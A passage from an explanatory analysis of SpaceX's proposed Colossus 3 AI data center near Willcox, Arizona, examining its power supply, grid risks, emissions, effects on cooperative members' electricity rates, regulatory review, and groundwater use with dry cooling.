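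The gap is widest at AEPCO. Mayes wrote that the first phase is 62 percent larger than AEPCO's whole supply, which would put that supply at about 0.93 gigawatts. Running nonstop for a year, it would produce about 8 million megawatt-hours, while the first phase would use more than 10 million.

| Compared with | Size | Colossus 3 at full load |
|---|---|---|
| The coal and gas plant at Apache | 0.625 GW | 9.6 times as large |
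| All generation AEPCO owns or contracts for | about 0.93 GW | 6.5 times as large |
| Arizona Public Service's record peak | a little over 9 GW | nearly two-thirds |
| All power plants in Arizona | a little over 30 GW | nearly one-fifth |

AEPCO's plants also have existing customers. SSVEC and four other local cooperatives joined AEPCO in asking state regulators for a faster way to approve large customers' power contracts, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC approves measure to ensure electric cooperative customers don't pay* (2026). SSVEC's present load is therefore presumably well under a gigawatt, and SpaceX would become by far its largest customer.

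SpaceX probably has to find closer to the full 6 gigawatts than to the 4.5 that Mayes asked about, because AEPCO doesn't have the power for the first phase either.

### Where the power would come from

Accounts conflict on what the Apache Generating Station would contribute. Occhino wrote on 22 November that, according to SpaceX, the plant would grow from about 1 gigawatt to more than 6. But SpaceX wrote in its letter two days later that Apache has no direct contract with the campus and that the power would come from across the Western grid.

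The letter is more reliable, because it is SpaceX's own signed account and is consistent with the budget. The $3.6 billion for grid upgrades comes to $600 per kilowatt of the campus's load. New power plants usually cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt, so the upgrade budget couldn't pay for another 5 gigawatts of generation at Apache, let alone the power lines.

The "1 gigawatt" in the Fortune article may include a solar and battery plant near the 625-megawatt coal and gas plant. Arizona Electric Power Cooperative (2026) told WECC, the body that oversees reliability on the Western grid, that the solar and battery plant, called Apache Solar 2 or Road Runner, began operating in December 2025 and can supply up to 261 megawatts. Together, the two plants could supply almost 0.9 gigawatts. Or the article's figures may describe the campus rather than the plant. At SSVEC's November board meeting, a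 member complained that the project had grown from one gigawatt to six, according to the Tucson Daily Brief's *SSVEC members voice opposition to SpaceX data center at co-op board meeting* (2026).

Even without a direct contract, much of Apache's output would probably flow to the campus next door, because electricity flows mainly along the lines with the least resistance, regardless of who pays for it. The distant plants that SpaceX paid would in effect serve Apache's old customers. AEPCO could also run Apache for more hours if high demand made that worthwhile. People living nearby could therefore see more coal and gas burned at the plant even if SpaceX bought none of its power.

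KJZZ reported that the campus would rely on gas turbines until AEPCO could generate the full 6 gigawatts. Voltgrid News found no confirmation of this from SpaceX, and KJZZ's report doesn't fit the company's promise of "no gas plant" or its plan to buy power wholesale.

*Elon Is Doing It Again*, a 2026 analysis by Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says SpaceX now builds so fast that "the power supply is often identified mid-flight." It also says xAI used truck-mounted turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

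SpaceX's Texas permit allows 35 turbines producing 750 megawatts and up to 248 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. To cover the first phase near Willcox, SpaceX would need about 70 such turbines, which could emit nearly 500 tons a year at the same rate. Building such a large power plant would clearly break SpaceX's promise.

AEPCO had its own plans to expand at Apache, so new gas turbines there wouldn't by themselves confirm KJZZ's report. The USDA Rural Utilities Service's *Apache GT7 & GT8 Environmental Assessment* covers a generation project for AEPCO and dates from August 2025, over a year before SpaceX's subsidiary applied to the county.

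De Leon reports that the cooperatives answered Mayes' questions about power in their letters of 30 November, which Supervisor Gomez urged residents to read. Neither letter can be a firm commitment to supply the campus while the electric service agreement is unfinished. County planners evidently didn't think the letters settled whether the campus would have enough power, since they still want new ones before each phase.

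Davis reported that a utility executive expects the supply to be largely solar and wind. A solar farm in the Southwest typically produces about 30 percent of its maximum output over a year, so supplying 42 million megawatt-hours from solar alone would take about 16 gigawatts of panels, or 68 plants the size of Road Runner.

Supplying the campus at night would be harder. At 80 percent load, it would use 48 to 67 gigawatt-hours between sunset and sunrise, depending on the season. SpaceX's 24 gigawatt-hours of batteries would cover half of a short summer night and a little over a third of a long winter one. Wind and batteries at the solar farms could supply some of the rest. On still nights, the campus would need gas, coal, nuclear or hydroelectric power, or would have to use less power.

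### How the power would reach the campus

AEPCO and SpaceX would start by signing contracts with power plant owners or traders. Because plants break down, utilities commonly keep about 15 percent in reserve, so a 6-gigawatt load that could never be interrupted would need nearly 7 gigawatts of dependable supply.

Other buyers will want the same power on the hottest days. Arizona's largest power company was already dealing with record summer demand as data centers added to it, according to Blasius (2026), in *Who pays as U.S. data center boom puts pressure on the power grid?*

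The buyers would also need capacity on the transmission lines between those plants and Willcox. Each line can carry only so much power, and the companies that own the lines sell the right to use them. A customer in Arizona can't use cheap wind power from New Mexico if other customers have reserved all the capacity on the lines in between.

The lines near the site would have to keep the campus running even if one failed. AEPCO's Road Runner plant connects to the grid at 230 kilovolts. A circuit at that voltage can carry perhaps 400 megawatts, depending on its length and equipment, so the full campus would need about 15 circuits, not counting any spares. Circuits at 500 kilovolts can carry several times as much, so they are a likelier choice for the later phases.

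The campus could get some of its power through Southline, a planned high-voltage line between southern New Mexico and southern Arizona. Southline Transmission owns part of the original site. A full gigawatt of the line's capacity would cover two-thirds of the first phase and a sixth of the full 6-gigawatt load, but the campus may not get that much because other customers will want capacity too.

Substations at the end of the lines would lower the voltage and divide the power among the buildings and batteries. Their large transformers can take years to arrive, so SpaceX would have to order many of them well in advance.

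The budget suggests that the later phases would be harder to connect than the first. It allots $0.5 billion to the first phase, or about $330 per kilowatt, and the remaining $3.1 billion to the other 4.5 gigawatts, or about $690 per kilowatt. The most likely explanation is that the first phase would use spare capacity on existing lines and the later phases would need new ones. That matches what the utility executive told Davis, who reported that the project would "eventually require new transmission lines."

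Large transmission lines in the West have often taken ten years or more to permit and build. AEPCO's 2026 report to WECC listed only one project above 200 kilovolts, the Road Runner plant, and did not yet include a major line for SpaceX. SpaceX could start construction in April 2027 and finish its first buildings long before anyone could deliver power to the last ones.

New generation close to the campus would reduce the need for new transmission lines. FERC, the federal agency that regulates interstate transmission, has described a proposal by SPP, a grid operator in the central United States, to limit a generator's output to the hourly demand of the large customer it serves nearby. The new supply and demand would roughly cancel out, so the rest of the grid would carry little extra power.

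A large gas plant beside the campus would fit that model best, but SpaceX has promised not to build one. Without it, neighbors avoid the exhaust, but the campus depends more on long transmission lines that other companies would have to build. Nearby solar farms with batteries could supply some of the power.

### Using less when power is short

SpaceX's offer to cut its load when the grid is under strain could help a great deal, because the grid is usually short of power for only a small part of the year. If those periods totaled 100 hours and SpaceX halved its load from 6 gigawatts to 3 during them, it would give up about 0.6 percent of the electricity it could use in a year, and utilities would need 3 gigawatts less supply at the peak.

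The electricity industry is starting to plan around flexible data centers. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found that data center flexibility makes regional grids more reliable, according to an article in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. The collection also reports that FERC has approved a "non-firm" transmission service for large customers in SPP's region. Customers on this service agree that the operator can cut them off first when the lines are full.

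SpaceX could use its batteries to draw less power from the grid without turning off any computers. The batteries would last four hours at full load, five at 80 percent, or eight if SpaceX also halved its computing, assuming they can discharge fast enough to carry the whole campus. The grid is most strained for about four or five hours on a summer evening, when solar output has faded and people still have their air conditioners on.

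The Arizona batteries would store four times as much energy as the ones SpaceX is installing at Colossus 2, its existing campus on the Tennessee-Mississippi border. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the Colossus 2 batteries will store 5.9 gigawatt-hours and could soon be the largest battery installation in the world. Mayes' count of 6,150 Megapacks fits the Arizona total, at about 3.9 megawatt-hours each.

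Recharging the batteries, however, would be slow. If the campus averages 4.8 gigawatts on a 6-gigawatt connection, it has 1.2 gigawatts left for recharging, which would take at least 20 hours. A full discharge and recharge would take slightly more than a day, so in a long heat wave the batteries would start each evening with a little less stored energy unless SpaceX also slowed its computers. Batteries would help even less if a plant or line failed for a week.

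The standby generators are too small to make much difference, though grid operators do sometimes want to use such machines. The Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-37* describes a request from SPP for authority to use backup generators and batteries at data centers during hot weather. In Arizona, the batteries would be far more useful than the generators.

How much the cooperatives could rely on SpaceX to cut its load depends on how much it must cut, for how many hours, with how much notice, and whether it could refuse. SpaceX would have a strong reason to refuse, because it rents out computing capacity to Anthropic and Google and would earn nothing from idle chips. The cooperatives could plan for a smaller peak if the electric service agreement let them order the cuts, but they would still need enough power for the full load if the cuts were voluntary.

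### The risk to the wider grid

Mayes says the campus could put Arizona's energy supply at risk. The danger is that the campus could grow faster than the supply. Utilities can safely connect a very large customer if enough new supply comes with it, so the campus's size alone doesn't prove the risk.

The cooperatives' sign-off before each phase would offer some protection, but it would cover only SpaceX's supply. If AEPCO outbid other utilities for power from existing plants, the campus would have enough power, but those utilities would have to find replacements. Regulators in other parts of the West would have little say over the deal. Mayes' warning is therefore stronger if SpaceX buys mostly from existing plants than if its contracts pay for new ones.

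Sudden changes in demand are a separate problem. At the November board meeting, SSVEC's members asked whether big swings at the campus could hurt service for their rural neighbors. When a company trains an AI model, thousands of chips can start and pause together, so the power they draw can jump or drop within seconds. A fault on a line could also make the whole campus disconnect at once. At full load, that would leave the grid with 6 gigawatts more supply than demand, and operators would have to cut generation very quickly to keep voltage and frequency within safe limits.

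Batteries are good at smoothing out the ordinary swings because they respond in a fraction of a second. SpaceX's planned chip factory in Texas would have both batteries and gas turbines. Discussing that project, the analyst Neil Osnato said in Facilities Dive that gas provides "energy and sustained capacity" while batteries provide "speed, stability, and continuity." Colossus 3 would have batteries but no gas plant, so it would depend on the grid for sustained power.

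Batteries have a drawback too. They need inverters to turn their direct current into the grid's alternating current, and inverters can distort it. Engineers can usually correct the distortion with filters and careful settings, but they have to study the site first. SSVEC's chief executive, Jason Bowling, told members that the cooperative's job includes a technical study of the proposal, and that it hadn't decided to support the project.

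The campus probably won't cause a regional blackout if the utilities do those studies and connect it one phase at a time. It is more likely to make power scarcer and more expensive on summer evenings, and the first phase is large enough to contribute to this.

### Emissions

The campus's effect on the climate would depend almost entirely on which power plants supplied it. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If gas supplied all 42 million megawatt-hours, the plants would emit about 17 million tons a year, about as much as 3.7 million typical American cars. Using 70 percent solar and wind and 30 percent gas would cut that to about 5 million tons. Coal emits more than twice as much as gas, so even a modest share of coal would raise the total noticeably.

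Buying enough solar power to match the campus's annual use wouldn't eliminate those emissions, because the campus could buy more than it needed at noon and still run on gas at midnight. If SpaceX signed contracts with existing solar and wind farms rather than new ones, the farms' old customers would also need other power, and much of that might come from gas or coal.

SpaceX could deal with both problems by paying for new plants and matching its use hour by hour. The cooperatives could require this in the power contract, but Davis reported that one utility's chief executive has said SpaceX won't commit to renewable energy for the campus. Without such a requirement, SpaceX and AEPCO could buy whatever power was cheapest, which on many nights would probably include gas.

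## Who would pay, and whether electricity bills would fall

SpaceX and the two cooperatives still have to agree on a price for the electricity. Bills for SSVEC's members could realistically fall, because even a modest markup on so much power would probably bring in more money than members pay in total for electricity at home. But no contract guarantees lower bills yet, and members could be worse off if AEPCO committed to buying years of power for SpaceX and SpaceX left early.

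### How one customer can change everyone's rates

Much of a utility's spending, such as on lines, debt and staff, hardly changes with how much power it sells. Suppose a utility has $100 million a year in these fixed costs and sells 1 million megawatt-hours. It has to charge $100 per megawatt-hour to cover them, plus the cost of the power itself. If a factory then buys another million megawatt-hours and the utility needs no new equipment to serve it, the charge for fixed costs falls to $50. The consultancy Bates White argues in *Leveraging Large Loads to Improve the US Electricity System* (2026) that data centers can lower rates this way, by "spreading existing costs over more MWs."

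The effect is strongest where a utility has equipment to spare, and AEPCO's whole supply is smaller than the first phase of the campus. SpaceX also wouldn't use most of SSVEC's 4,100 miles of line, which carry power to more than 60,000 connections such as houses, shops and farm pumps. Most of any saving would therefore have to come from charging SpaceX more than the cost of serving it and using the difference to help the cooperatives' other customers. The negotiators would decide how large that difference is.

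A very large customer can also push rates up. At SSVEC's November board meeting, members asked whether serving the campus would force the cooperative to buy more expensive wholesale power, the Tucson Daily Brief reports. It could, if AEPCO pooled SpaceX's purchases with everyone else's and charged the average price. Other cooperatives avoid this by keeping their largest customers out of the pool. Basin Electric, which supplies local cooperatives in Wyoming and other states, runs a separate program for technology customers of 25 megawatts or more, according to *Cooperative Large Load Solutions* (2026), a guide to the options in Wyoming.

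Even with separate accounts, SpaceX's purchases could raise the market price for everyone else. Customers of Tucson Electric Power or Arizona Public Service (APS) could pay some of that increase, and they would get none of the benefits SpaceX has promised to cooperative members.

The other danger is paying for equipment or power that nobody needs. Synapse's *Large Load Policy Guide* (2026), written for New Mexico's utility regulator, warns that existing customers face more risk if an expected load never arrives. CoBank's *Key considerations for serving large loads* describes how some large industrial customers grew quickly from the 1950s to the 1970s, then closed or moved abroad, leaving cooperatives with equipment they didn't need and their remaining customers with higher rates.

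More recently, American Electric Power's utilities in three states secured 750 megawatts of supply from power plants for data centers that never came, then tried to sell it, according to EUCI, which runs courses for the electricity industry. SpaceX would need twice that much for its first phase.

### The promised cut in bills

SpaceX has described the savings in several ways, which De Leon compared:

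| Where | Size of the cut | Who would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 12 November | Up to 20% | "Cooperative members" |
| Post on X, 25 November | Up to 40% | SSVEC's residential customers |
| SpaceX's project page | 10–40% | All SSVEC members, for the life of the project |
| Summary of the 30 November application | 10–40% | "Qualified SSVEC residential accounts" |
| Electric service section of that application | Roughly 20%, which SpaceX attributes to SSVEC | SSVEC's residential customers |

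SpaceX told De Leon that the 40 percent figure is consistent with its 10 to 40 percent range. That is true, but it doesn't explain who would qualify. A farmer with an irrigation pump, as an SSVEC member, would expect a cut after reading the project page, but the application doesn't promise one for pumps. Under the application, any cut would also depend on state approval, the money available and the unfinished negotiations. In a letter included in the application, SSVEC wrote that the benefits "are not guaranteed," De Leon reports.

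The full campus would use four times as much power as the first phase, and the top of the 10 to 40 percent range is also four times the bottom. The application's summary gives a roughly fourfold range for the SSVEC Foundation too, from $13 million to $53 million a year. The low figures are therefore probably for one phase and the high ones for all four. If so, a household might get 10 percent off for the first few years and 40 percent only if SpaceX finished the campus. SSVEC's 20 percent could be its estimate for a half-built campus, or a more cautious estimate for the whole campus.

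### What $260 million a year would mean

SpaceX has given larger figures for the benefits to the cooperatives. Its project page lists $260 million a year for SSVEC members, "on top of residential bill reduction," and $200 million a year for AEPCO members statewide. But on 3 December the company told De Leon that the $260 million includes the bill reduction, money for the SSVEC Foundation and new capital credits for members.

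The campus would use about 42 million megawatt-hours a year, so $260 million works out to a margin of about $6.20 per megawatt-hour. If wholesale power costs $50 per megawatt-hour, a plausible price for a round-the-clock supply, SpaceX would pay about 12 percent above cost. If the $200 million for AEPCO also came from a markup, it would add $4.80, for a total of 22 percent. SpaceX might accept that to get its campus connected quickly, since $460 million a year is less than 1 percent of what it expects to spend on the project. But it would have good reason to negotiate for less.

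The cost of the bill cut depends on what households pay now. Suppose 50,000 of SSVEC's services are homes paying $150 a month each. Together they would pay $90 million a year, so a 40 percent cut would cost $36 million and a 10 percent cut $9 million. Assuming the same margin per megawatt-hour, and that the low ends of SpaceX's ranges are for one phase, the money would divide roughly like this:

| Per year | All four phases | First phase only |
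|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 42 million MWh | 10.5 million MWh |
| Total benefit to SSVEC members | $260 million | $65 million |
| Cut in household bills | $36 million (40%) | $9 million (10%) |
| SSVEC Foundation | $53 million | $13 million |
| Left for capital credits | $171 million | $43 million |

The bill cut would be a small part of the total. Even if SpaceX stopped after one phase, as it might, a margin of $6.20 could pay for a 20 percent cut more than three times over. SpaceX can afford the bill cut it promised. The greater concern for members is whether the electric service agreement will require it, since the county's permit conditions would not.

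By this estimate, about two-thirds of the benefit would be capital credits, and it isn't clear who would get them. Cooperatives usually allocate the credits in proportion to each member's purchases. Jason Bowling, SSVEC's chief executive, said in November that SpaceX isn't a member "until they apply for membership." If it joined, the campus's first phase alone would probably use about ten times as much power as all the other members combined. Under the usual method, most of the credits would then go to SpaceX unless the agreement required it to give them up or kept its account separate. Cooperatives often hold credits for years before paying them out, so a credit is worth less to a household than the same amount off this month's bill.

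Higher wholesale prices would reduce the savings. At a retail rate of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 20 percent cut would save households 3 cents. If SSVEC paid 1 cent more for wholesale power and passed the increase on, households would lose a third of that saving, or two-thirds of the saving from a 10 percent cut. AEPCO could limit the loss by reserving its existing plants and contracts for its existing customers, who would then be less exposed to market prices.

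### What SpaceX's safeguards would cover

SpaceX has proposed to pay for its energy, prepay the grid upgrades and post financial security. Each safeguard would protect the cooperatives from a different loss, but none would protect them fully.

SpaceX's energy payments would cover the cost of the power it uses. But if it uses much less than planned, AEPCO may still have to pay its suppliers for a fixed amount it promised to buy. Utilities commonly guard against this with a minimum bill, which the customer owes even if it uses little power. In summarizing SpaceX's letter to the commission, De Leon does not mention a minimum bill or the length of the contract.

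One of the main questions SSVEC members asked at the November meeting was who would be left with the bill if the cooperative borrowed to build lines and SpaceX pulled out. Prepaying for the upgrades answers that question, but the agreement would still need to make SpaceX pay the actual cost, not just the estimate. A 10 percent overrun on the $3.6 billion budget would be $360 million, four times what SSVEC's households pay in a year by the estimate above.

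The cooperatives would own the new equipment, so they would also have to maintain it. If upkeep and insurance came to 2 percent of its cost, they would need $72 million a year for the full set of upgrades. SpaceX could cover that while it was a customer. If it left, the cooperatives could sell some of the equipment, use it for someone else or shut it down. Several members reasonably asked who would pay to remove lines that nobody wanted.

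Financial security, such as a cash deposit or a bank's promise to pay, would cover unpaid bills up to a fixed amount. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the full campus's power bill would be about $175 million a month, so three months of security would have to exceed $500 million. Even that security could fall short if SpaceX left in the middle of a long supply contract. Suppose AEPCO had agreed to buy 10.5 million megawatt-hours a year for the first phase at $50 and could resell the power for only $35. It would lose about $158 million a year, or nearly $800 million over five years. All the cooperatives that AEPCO serves, including some far from Cochise County, would bear the loss. If market prices had risen instead, AEPCO would make money.

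SpaceX wrote that it and AEPCO would buy the wholesale power. If SpaceX signed the supply contracts itself, it would bear most of this risk, but if AEPCO signed them, the cooperatives would bear whatever risk the security did not cover. The customer under the electric service agreement would be a SpaceX subsidiary, which may own little beyond the campus. The cooperatives might have trouble collecting from SpaceX unless it guaranteed the subsidiary's payments.

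Bowling told members that the deal has "substantial potential benefits," but that any protections the cooperative relies on must be in "enforceable agreements, not just bullets on a PowerPoint slide." It seems right that the bill cut should also be in an enforceable agreement.

### What the Corporation Commission would review

The Arizona Corporation Commission would review the electric service agreement under a faster process that the cooperatives requested and commissioners approved unanimously in August. The commission says its staff must check, at least, that the agreement is in the public interest, that its rates are reasonable, and that no other class of customers of AEPCO or the local cooperatives would subsidize the new one. The commissioners can then approve, reject or change the agreement.

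The subsidy test offers some protection, but it requires less than SpaceX has promised, because an agreement that left household bills unchanged could pass. The test also covers only the cooperatives' customers, so it wouldn't account for higher market prices for customers of APS or Tucson Electric Power. Commissioners could choose to consider those prices under the broader public interest test.

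Tucson Electric Power's contract for a data center in Pima County is the closest Arizona precedent. The Corporation Commission approved it 4-1 in December 2025 (Garcia, 2025, *ACC Approves TEP Energy Supply Agreement, Ensures Customer Protections*). The contract runs for 10 years and includes minimum monthly bills, termination fees and a gradual increase in load over 18 months. The developer also pays for any new infrastructure that serves only its campus. Nick Myers, then the commission's vice chair, said the project would lower transmission costs for everyone else.

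Commissioner Rachel Walden supports building data centers in Arizona but voted against the contract. She wanted a longer term, more money up front for infrastructure and tougher penalties for leaving early, so that existing customers wouldn't be "holding the bag." SpaceX's offer to prepay would meet much of her demand for money up front. A longer term and tougher penalties matter even more for Colossus 3, because the cooperatives are so small compared with their new customer.

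The Corporation Commission also said in the Tucson case that the type of project didn't affect its vote. County commissioners who doubt that an AI campus belongs near Willcox therefore can't count on the state to reject it.

Most of the terms missing from De Leon's summary of SpaceX's letter are common in Arizona. The Corporation Commission held a workshop on large customers in April, and *Chairman Myers* (Garcia, 2026) lists the protections that the state's utilities already use, including longer contracts, minimum bills, termination provisions, collateral and charging a customer directly for the power plants and lines it needs. APS says its contracts with the largest users include deposits, minimum billing and termination terms. SSVEC's members could reasonably expect SpaceX to accept all of these terms.

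Everyone at the workshop, including data center companies, agreed that large users should pay all the costs they cause, but they can still disagree about which costs those are. In August, Microsoft, one of the world's largest data center operators, complained that service agreements for data centers in Wisconsin fail to protect ratepayers (Howland 2026, *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*).

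### What has happened to rates elsewhere in Arizona

Mendoza's *Rising utility bills in Tucson have locals suspicious of data centers* (2026) reports that Americans' electric bills have risen by an average of 30 percent in five years, and that people in Tucson have blamed a local data center for a large increase there. In November the Corporation Commission granted Tucson Electric Power a rate increase of nearly 10 percent, according to AZPM's *Arizona's utilities regulators grant Tucson Electric Power a nearly 10% rate hike* (2026). If residents are blaming the Pima County project, it probably isn't the main cause, because the commission approved its power contract less than a year before the increase, and utilities usually raise rates to recover money they have already spent.

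APS provides better evidence because it has served large data centers for years. The Phoenix television station 12News analyzed the utility's data and found that about $587 million in costs tied to large users may have shifted to homes and smaller businesses between 2023 and 2025, or roughly $130 a year for each of APS's 1.5 million customers. The figure appears in *ACC Chair Kevin Thompson's Industry Ties Raise Questions About Who Benefits*, a press release by the advocacy group Climate Power that attacked one of the commissioners days before the November election. Mayes has called for an investigation in her office's *Attorney General Mayes Urges Arizona Corporation Commission to Investigate*.

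APS asked to raise rates by about 14 percent for homes and 45 percent for extra-large users, according to *APS electrical rate case nears decision, with a 14% residential increase* (Blasius, 2026). The larger increase for extra-large users also suggests that APS does not think they already pay their full share. APS wrote in its application that it had never grown so fast and that large, steady users were responsible for almost all of the growth, according to Arizona Agenda's *A new formula for the power players*.

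The Arizona Free Enterprise Club, an advocacy group, disagrees in *Arizona Corporation Commission Could Saddle Ratepayers with 14% Rate Hikes*. It says data centers haven't raised rates yet, because rate cases lag behind utilities' investments, and it blames spending on green energy instead. The timing argument is good for data centers that have just arrived, but weaker for APS, which has had a special rate for large, steady users since 2017.

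APS introduced the rate so that these customers would pay what it costs to serve them, and nine years later people still disagree about whether they do. SSVEC could face the same problem, because a price that covers the cost of serving SpaceX in 2028 could be too low by 2035 if wholesale power or new lines become more expensive. APS has proposed checking its costs every year and charging large customers for any increase they cause, according to its *Data Centers How We're Protecting Customers While Planning for Big Energy Needs*. SSVEC and AEPCO could ask for the same terms in their agreement with SpaceX.

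A judge issued a recommended decision in the APS case on 27 November, Sult reported in *APS Rate Case Draft Decision Proposes Rejecting Solar Fee Increase* (2026). According to the Corporation Commission's July notice, *What's next in the APS rate case*, commissioners have until 31 December to vote on it, so they will probably rule before they see a final agreement for Colossus 3. Lea Márquez Peterson, the commission's longest-serving member, said in November that officials had talked for years about growth paying for growth and that customers were now "asking for proof," Howland reported in *Arizona's longest-tenured utility commissioner on large loads, affordability and Western markets* (2026). If commissioners approve anything close to the 45 percent increase, SSVEC's members will have a strong argument against giving SpaceX a fixed price for the life of the campus.

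## How much water the campus would use

If dry cooling works as SpaceX expects, the finished campus would use about as much water each year as three acres of nearby farmland. The power plants supplying it could evaporate more than 2,000 times as much, though most of those plants would probably be far from Willcox. The main local risk is that the Apache plant next door would run more and pump more groundwater.

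### Why water is contested near Willcox

The Willcox basin covers 1,911 square miles of Cochise and Graham counties, and more than 90 percent of its water comes from wells. According to the Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Willcox AMA Management Plan Development* (2025), an average of about 206,000 acre-feet a year left the aquifer over the latest five years, while about 52,000 went back in. The department calls the shortfall, about 154,000 acre-feet a year, overdraft.

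The Arizona Department of Water Resources (2024) reported that water levels fell by as much as 400 feet between 1940 and 2015 and that the aquifer lost an estimated 5.7 million acre-feet. Even if all pumping stopped, the aquifer would take more than 280 years to recover, according to department figures in the Arizona Daily Star. The decline has sped up. Levels dropped by an average of 2.28 feet a year from 1990 to 2021, but by 3.28 feet a year from 2015 to 2021, according to the Arizona Daily Star's report on the state's proposed plan for the basin.

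As the water table falls, people with shallow wells have to drill deeper or go without. Rona McMillan and Mark Jorve, who grow wine grapes southeast of Willcox, told the Arizona Daily Star early this year that they had spent more than $100,000 on a new well and pump two years before. The water had since dropped another 20 feet. McMillan said some people in the area had been filling tanks at a station in Willcox and hauling the water home.

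The land is also sinking. Groundwater helps hold open the spaces between grains of sediment, so the sediment compacts when pumping removes the water. The aquifer permanently loses that storage space, even if water returns, as PreventionWeb explains. The state measured sinking of up to 6.3 inches a year in 2025 and 2026, so the resident who described a four-foot drop since 2010 could well be right about some places. Geologists have mapped 55 miles of earth fissures in the basin since 2009, and some have affected roads, a gas pipeline and a power facility.

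Farms do most of the pumping. Riverview, the dairy company that settled with Mayes in January, estimated in 2022 that it used about 110,000 acre-feet a year, more than half the basin's total. SpaceX estimates that the campus would use up to 10 acre-feet a year, an amount Riverview used about every 50 minutes.

The basin had no groundwater regulations until the state made it an Active Management Area on 8 January 2025, a little over two years after voters rejected the idea. The Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Director's Order Creating the Willcox AMA* generally limits irrigation to land that was legally irrigated in the five years before October 2024. Anyone with a well that can pump more than 35 gallons a minute needs a right or permit to use it.

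The state has also proposed that most farms cut their water use by 10 percent over 15 years, as a first step toward halving the overdraft by 2075. Western Water's *Willcox, Arizona groundwater plan targets 50% reduction by 2075* listed a public hearing for 16 November 2026. The department expected to adopt its first plan in January 2027 and enforce the conservation rules from January 2029, almost two years after SpaceX wants to start building.

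Under these rules, a company can still buy the right to someone else's past industrial pumping and, with state approval, pump the water from a different place in the basin. De Leon reports that the county's zoning rules don't limit how much water a project can use. Existing law therefore wouldn't hold the campus to 10 acre-feet a year, so SpaceX's promise not to drill a well and the planners' proposed ban on new wells matter a great deal.

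### How dry cooling works

Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a campus drawing 6 gigawatts has to get rid of about 6 gigawatts of heat. Many data centers do this by running warm water through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away. The operator then adds water to replace what evaporated. Oracle (2026), which uses closed-loop cooling at its own large AI campuses, says data centers with evaporative cooling need millions of gallons of water a day.

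If Colossus 3 used 42 million megawatt-hours a year and removed all the heat by evaporating water, it would evaporate about 50,000 acre-feet a year, which would increase the basin's overdraft by a third. Evaporating a gallon of water absorbs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one megawatt-hour takes roughly 390 gallons.

Real data centers usually use much less water, because many use evaporation only in hot weather or not at all. U.S. data centers directly consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to federal figures in Fortune (2026). They used roughly 176 million megawatt-hours of electricity that year, which works out to about 100 gallons per megawatt-hour. Even at that rate, the campus would need about 13,000 acre-feet a year.

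Dry cooling avoids this by working like a car radiator. A typical system for AI chips has four steps:

1. Liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and picks up their heat.
2. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop of liquid without mixing the two.
3. Pumps send the second liquid outdoors, through thin tubes with metal fins, while fans blow air across them.
4. The air carries off the heat, and the cooled liquid returns to the building.

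The liquid stays in the pipes, so the system needs little water after the first fill.

The drawback is that the liquid can't get cooler than the outside air, and in practice it stays perhaps 10 to 15 degrees Fahrenheit warmer. On a 100-degree afternoon, it would return to the chips at 110 degrees or more. An evaporative tower could cool it well below the air temperature, especially in dry desert air, so SpaceX would be giving up evaporation where it works unusually well. The site is also more than 4,000 feet above sea level, where the air is over a tenth thinner than at the coast, so the fans would have to move more of it.

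Some of the newest AI systems can run on liquid that warm. Equipment that can't would need chillers, which work like air conditioners and use much more electricity than fans. If a quarter of the heat had to go through chillers on a hot afternoon, and each unit of electricity removed four units of heat, the chillers would draw about 375 megawatts, or 6 percent of the campus's full load. Since the 6 gigawatts is for the whole campus, the main effect would be less computing on hot days, when the grid is also under the most strain.

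The basic technology of dry cooling is well established, and SpaceX could add capacity by installing more units. Keeping so many units from heating each other is harder. Spread over the 797 acres for the main buildings, 6 gigawatts of heat is nearly twice what the midday sun delivers to the same ground. If hot air from one row of coolers blew into the next, both the liquid and the chips would run hotter. SpaceX can reduce the problem with taller equipment and wider spacing, which may be part of why it wants to build coolers up to 80 feet high.

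Beale, the developer of a data center near Tucson called Project Blue, accepted these costs when it switched from water to air cooling after the city council refused to annex the site and supply water, the Arizona Daily Star reported. SpaceX has a business reason to do the same. It told investors in June that water scarcity, drought and water rules could limit data center development, according to Ars Technica's *How some data center operators are tackling their water use problems* (2026).

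Dry cooling saves much more water than power plants use to generate the extra electricity it needs. If it raised the campus's electricity use by 5 percent, and gas plants with cooling towers supplied the difference, those plants would evaporate about 1,300 more acre-feet a year, a tenth of the water the campus would use at the national average for data centers.

On the hottest days, an operator would be tempted to spray water into the air to cool it before it reaches the coolers. If sprays removed a fifth of the campus's heat for 500 hours a year, they would use about 700 acre-feet, or 70 times SpaceX's highest estimate for routine use. The planners' conditions would forbid using groundwater for this but would allow treated wastewater from the power plant.

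### What the campus itself would use

SpaceX's estimate of 7 to 10 acre-feet a year covers routine use once the campus is finished. It leaves out the first fill of the cooling loops and construction water, as De Leon points out. A fuller account of the site looks roughly like this:

| Use | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Routine use, mostly drinking water and restrooms | 7–10 acre-feet a year | SpaceX's estimate |
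| First fill of the cooling loops | 9–18 acre-feet, once | 3–6 million gallons, from the application |
| Later refills | 1–4 acre-feet a year on average | Assumes new liquid every 5–10 years |
| Construction and dust control | Perhaps 150 acre-feet a year during construction | Illustration, explained below |

The routine figure is plausible. With about 1,000 permanent workers, it comes to 9 to 13 gallons per person per working day, which is reasonable for restrooms, sinks and drinking but leaves little for leaks, washing dust off the coolers or testing fire equipment. Beale expects Project Blue to use 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, according to the Arizona Daily Star, and its state permits allow up to 96.5. Project Jupiter, a planned data center in New Mexico with closed-loop cooling, would use 7.5 million gallons a year, or 23 acre-feet, according to The Border Chronicle's *As AI Data Centers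 Target the Water-Scarce Borderlands*. SpaceX could use two or three times its estimate without noticeably affecting the aquifer, though it would then exceed the planners' proposed cap of 15 acre-feet.

The refill estimate comes from Project Blue, where the operator would replace the liquid every 5 to 10 years. SpaceX may replace it more or less often, but the amount would be small either way.

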